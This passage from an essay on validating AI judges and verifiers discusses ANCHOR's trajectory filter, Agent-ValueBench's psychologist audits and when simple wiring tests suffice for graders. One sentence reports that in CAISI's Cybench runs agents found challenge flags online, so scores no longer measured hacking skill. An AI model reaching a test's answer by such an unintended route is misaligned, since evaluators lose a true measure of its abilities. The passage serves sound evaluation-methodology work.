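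For training data, precision is still the most useful figure, because wrongly discarding a good run wastes some money but doesn't put a bad example into the data. If the measured precision applies to all 1,777 runs in the final collection, about 230 are failures, or between 140 and 370 allowing for the interval. The researchers conclude that the verifier is a "reasonably reliable filter while remaining imperfect", which is fair if it refers to the runs the filter lets through.

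The 87% does not justify using the same verifier to measure another agent's success rate. That would require the miss rate, and the verifier's job would also be different. In ANCHOR, a model writes a task description to fit what the agent did, then judges whether the run satisfies that description. An agent that clicks the wrong font size can therefore succeed at a revised task, whereas in an ordinary evaluation the task stays fixed and the same click is a failure.

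### Agent-ValueBench: blind raters and a frozen benchmark

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures which of two conflicting values an agent favours in each of 4,335 tasks. A judge scores the agent's run on a rubric with separate items for each value.

The researchers separated the construction of the benchmark from its testing. During construction, psychologists reviewed all 5,120 candidate tasks, removed 785, and repaired or rewrote 693 of the rest. The team then froze the benchmark and tested samples from it. In these tests, the raters generally didn't know which model had produced a run or how the judge had scored it. The paper describes both the reviewers and the raters as psychologists but doesn't make clear whether they were different people.

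To test the judge, three psychologists scored 100 real runs with the same rubrics.

| Psychologists' result | Runs | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent favoured one value | 85 | 80 |
| Near tie | 15 | 12 |

The published figures imply that the judge picked the opposite value in only two of the 85 runs and scored the other three disagreements as near ties. On single rubric items, the judge most often differed from the psychologists by giving full credit where they gave partial credit.

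This is good evidence that the judge applies the rubrics much as psychologists do, but not that the rubrics measure the right thing, because the raters had to follow them exactly as written. To check the rubrics themselves, Dong and colleagues separately had experts rate 60 rubrics for relevance and coverage. In another audit, people gave each of 300 runs an overall judgement, which matched the rubric's result in 274 (91%).

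The evidence is weaker for comparing models. On one set of moral values, the 14 models' average scores all fell between 5.94 and 6.27 on a ten-point scale, a range narrower than the judge's average error of 0.44 points on a single run. Random errors mostly cancel out over many runs, but a tendency to score one model too high would not. The audit included only about seven runs per model, too few to detect such a tendency. The data therefore provide stronger support for the finding that the models' scores are similar than for any ranking of the models.

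Dong and colleagues describe their weaker evidence accurately. In 1,200 runs, the rubric's result usually matched a count of the behaviours expected for each value. They call this a check of internal consistency, because the rubrics and the expected behaviours share a source. They also tested whether every environment loads and whether all 8,670 reference runs replay correctly. They claim only "engineering validity" from these wiring tests, which are sufficient for that claim.

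### When wiring tests are enough

Hand-built test cases can be enough when grading requires no interpretation. Suppose a model must return one letter from A to D in a fixed field, and a script compares it with an answer key that people have already checked. The builders can read the whole rule and test every kind of input: a right letter, a wrong letter, an empty field and an invalid reply. Labelling hundreds of real answers by hand would only repeat the script's comparison.

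Similarly, reviewers in the brain-scan study confirmed all 27 results they checked on two simpler benchmarks, one with an answer key and one about choosing the right tool. All 11 of their disagreements were among the 245 results where a judge had to decide how well evidence supported a claim. Finding no errors in 27 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%, so the count is a weaker reason to trust an exact-match grader than the fact that anyone can inspect its rule.

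Even then, the tests support only the claim that the grader can tell whether an answer matches the key. In CAISI's Cybench runs, the grader correctly accepted flags that agents had found online, but the score no longer measured hacking skill. The tests also depend on the answer format staying the same. If models start to write "The answer is B" and the builders add a parser to extract the letter, they should check the parser on real replies.

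An early prototype may also need only wiring tests. If a team is still deciding what to measure and reads every transcript anyway, nobody depends on the judge's error rate. The definition of what to measure will probably change soon, and expensive labels might then have to be redone. *LLJ Cards* recommends a small pilot at this stage that includes both random and difficult cases. The pilot can reveal an unclear definition before the team pays for a full set of labels.

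The team needs measured error rates once someone relies on the verdicts without reading the runs, for example to publish a success rate, choose between two agents or block a release. If people read every flagged run, they will catch the false alarms themselves, so wiring tests may be enough for longer. But once they treat the unflagged runs as clean, they need to know how much the judge misses.
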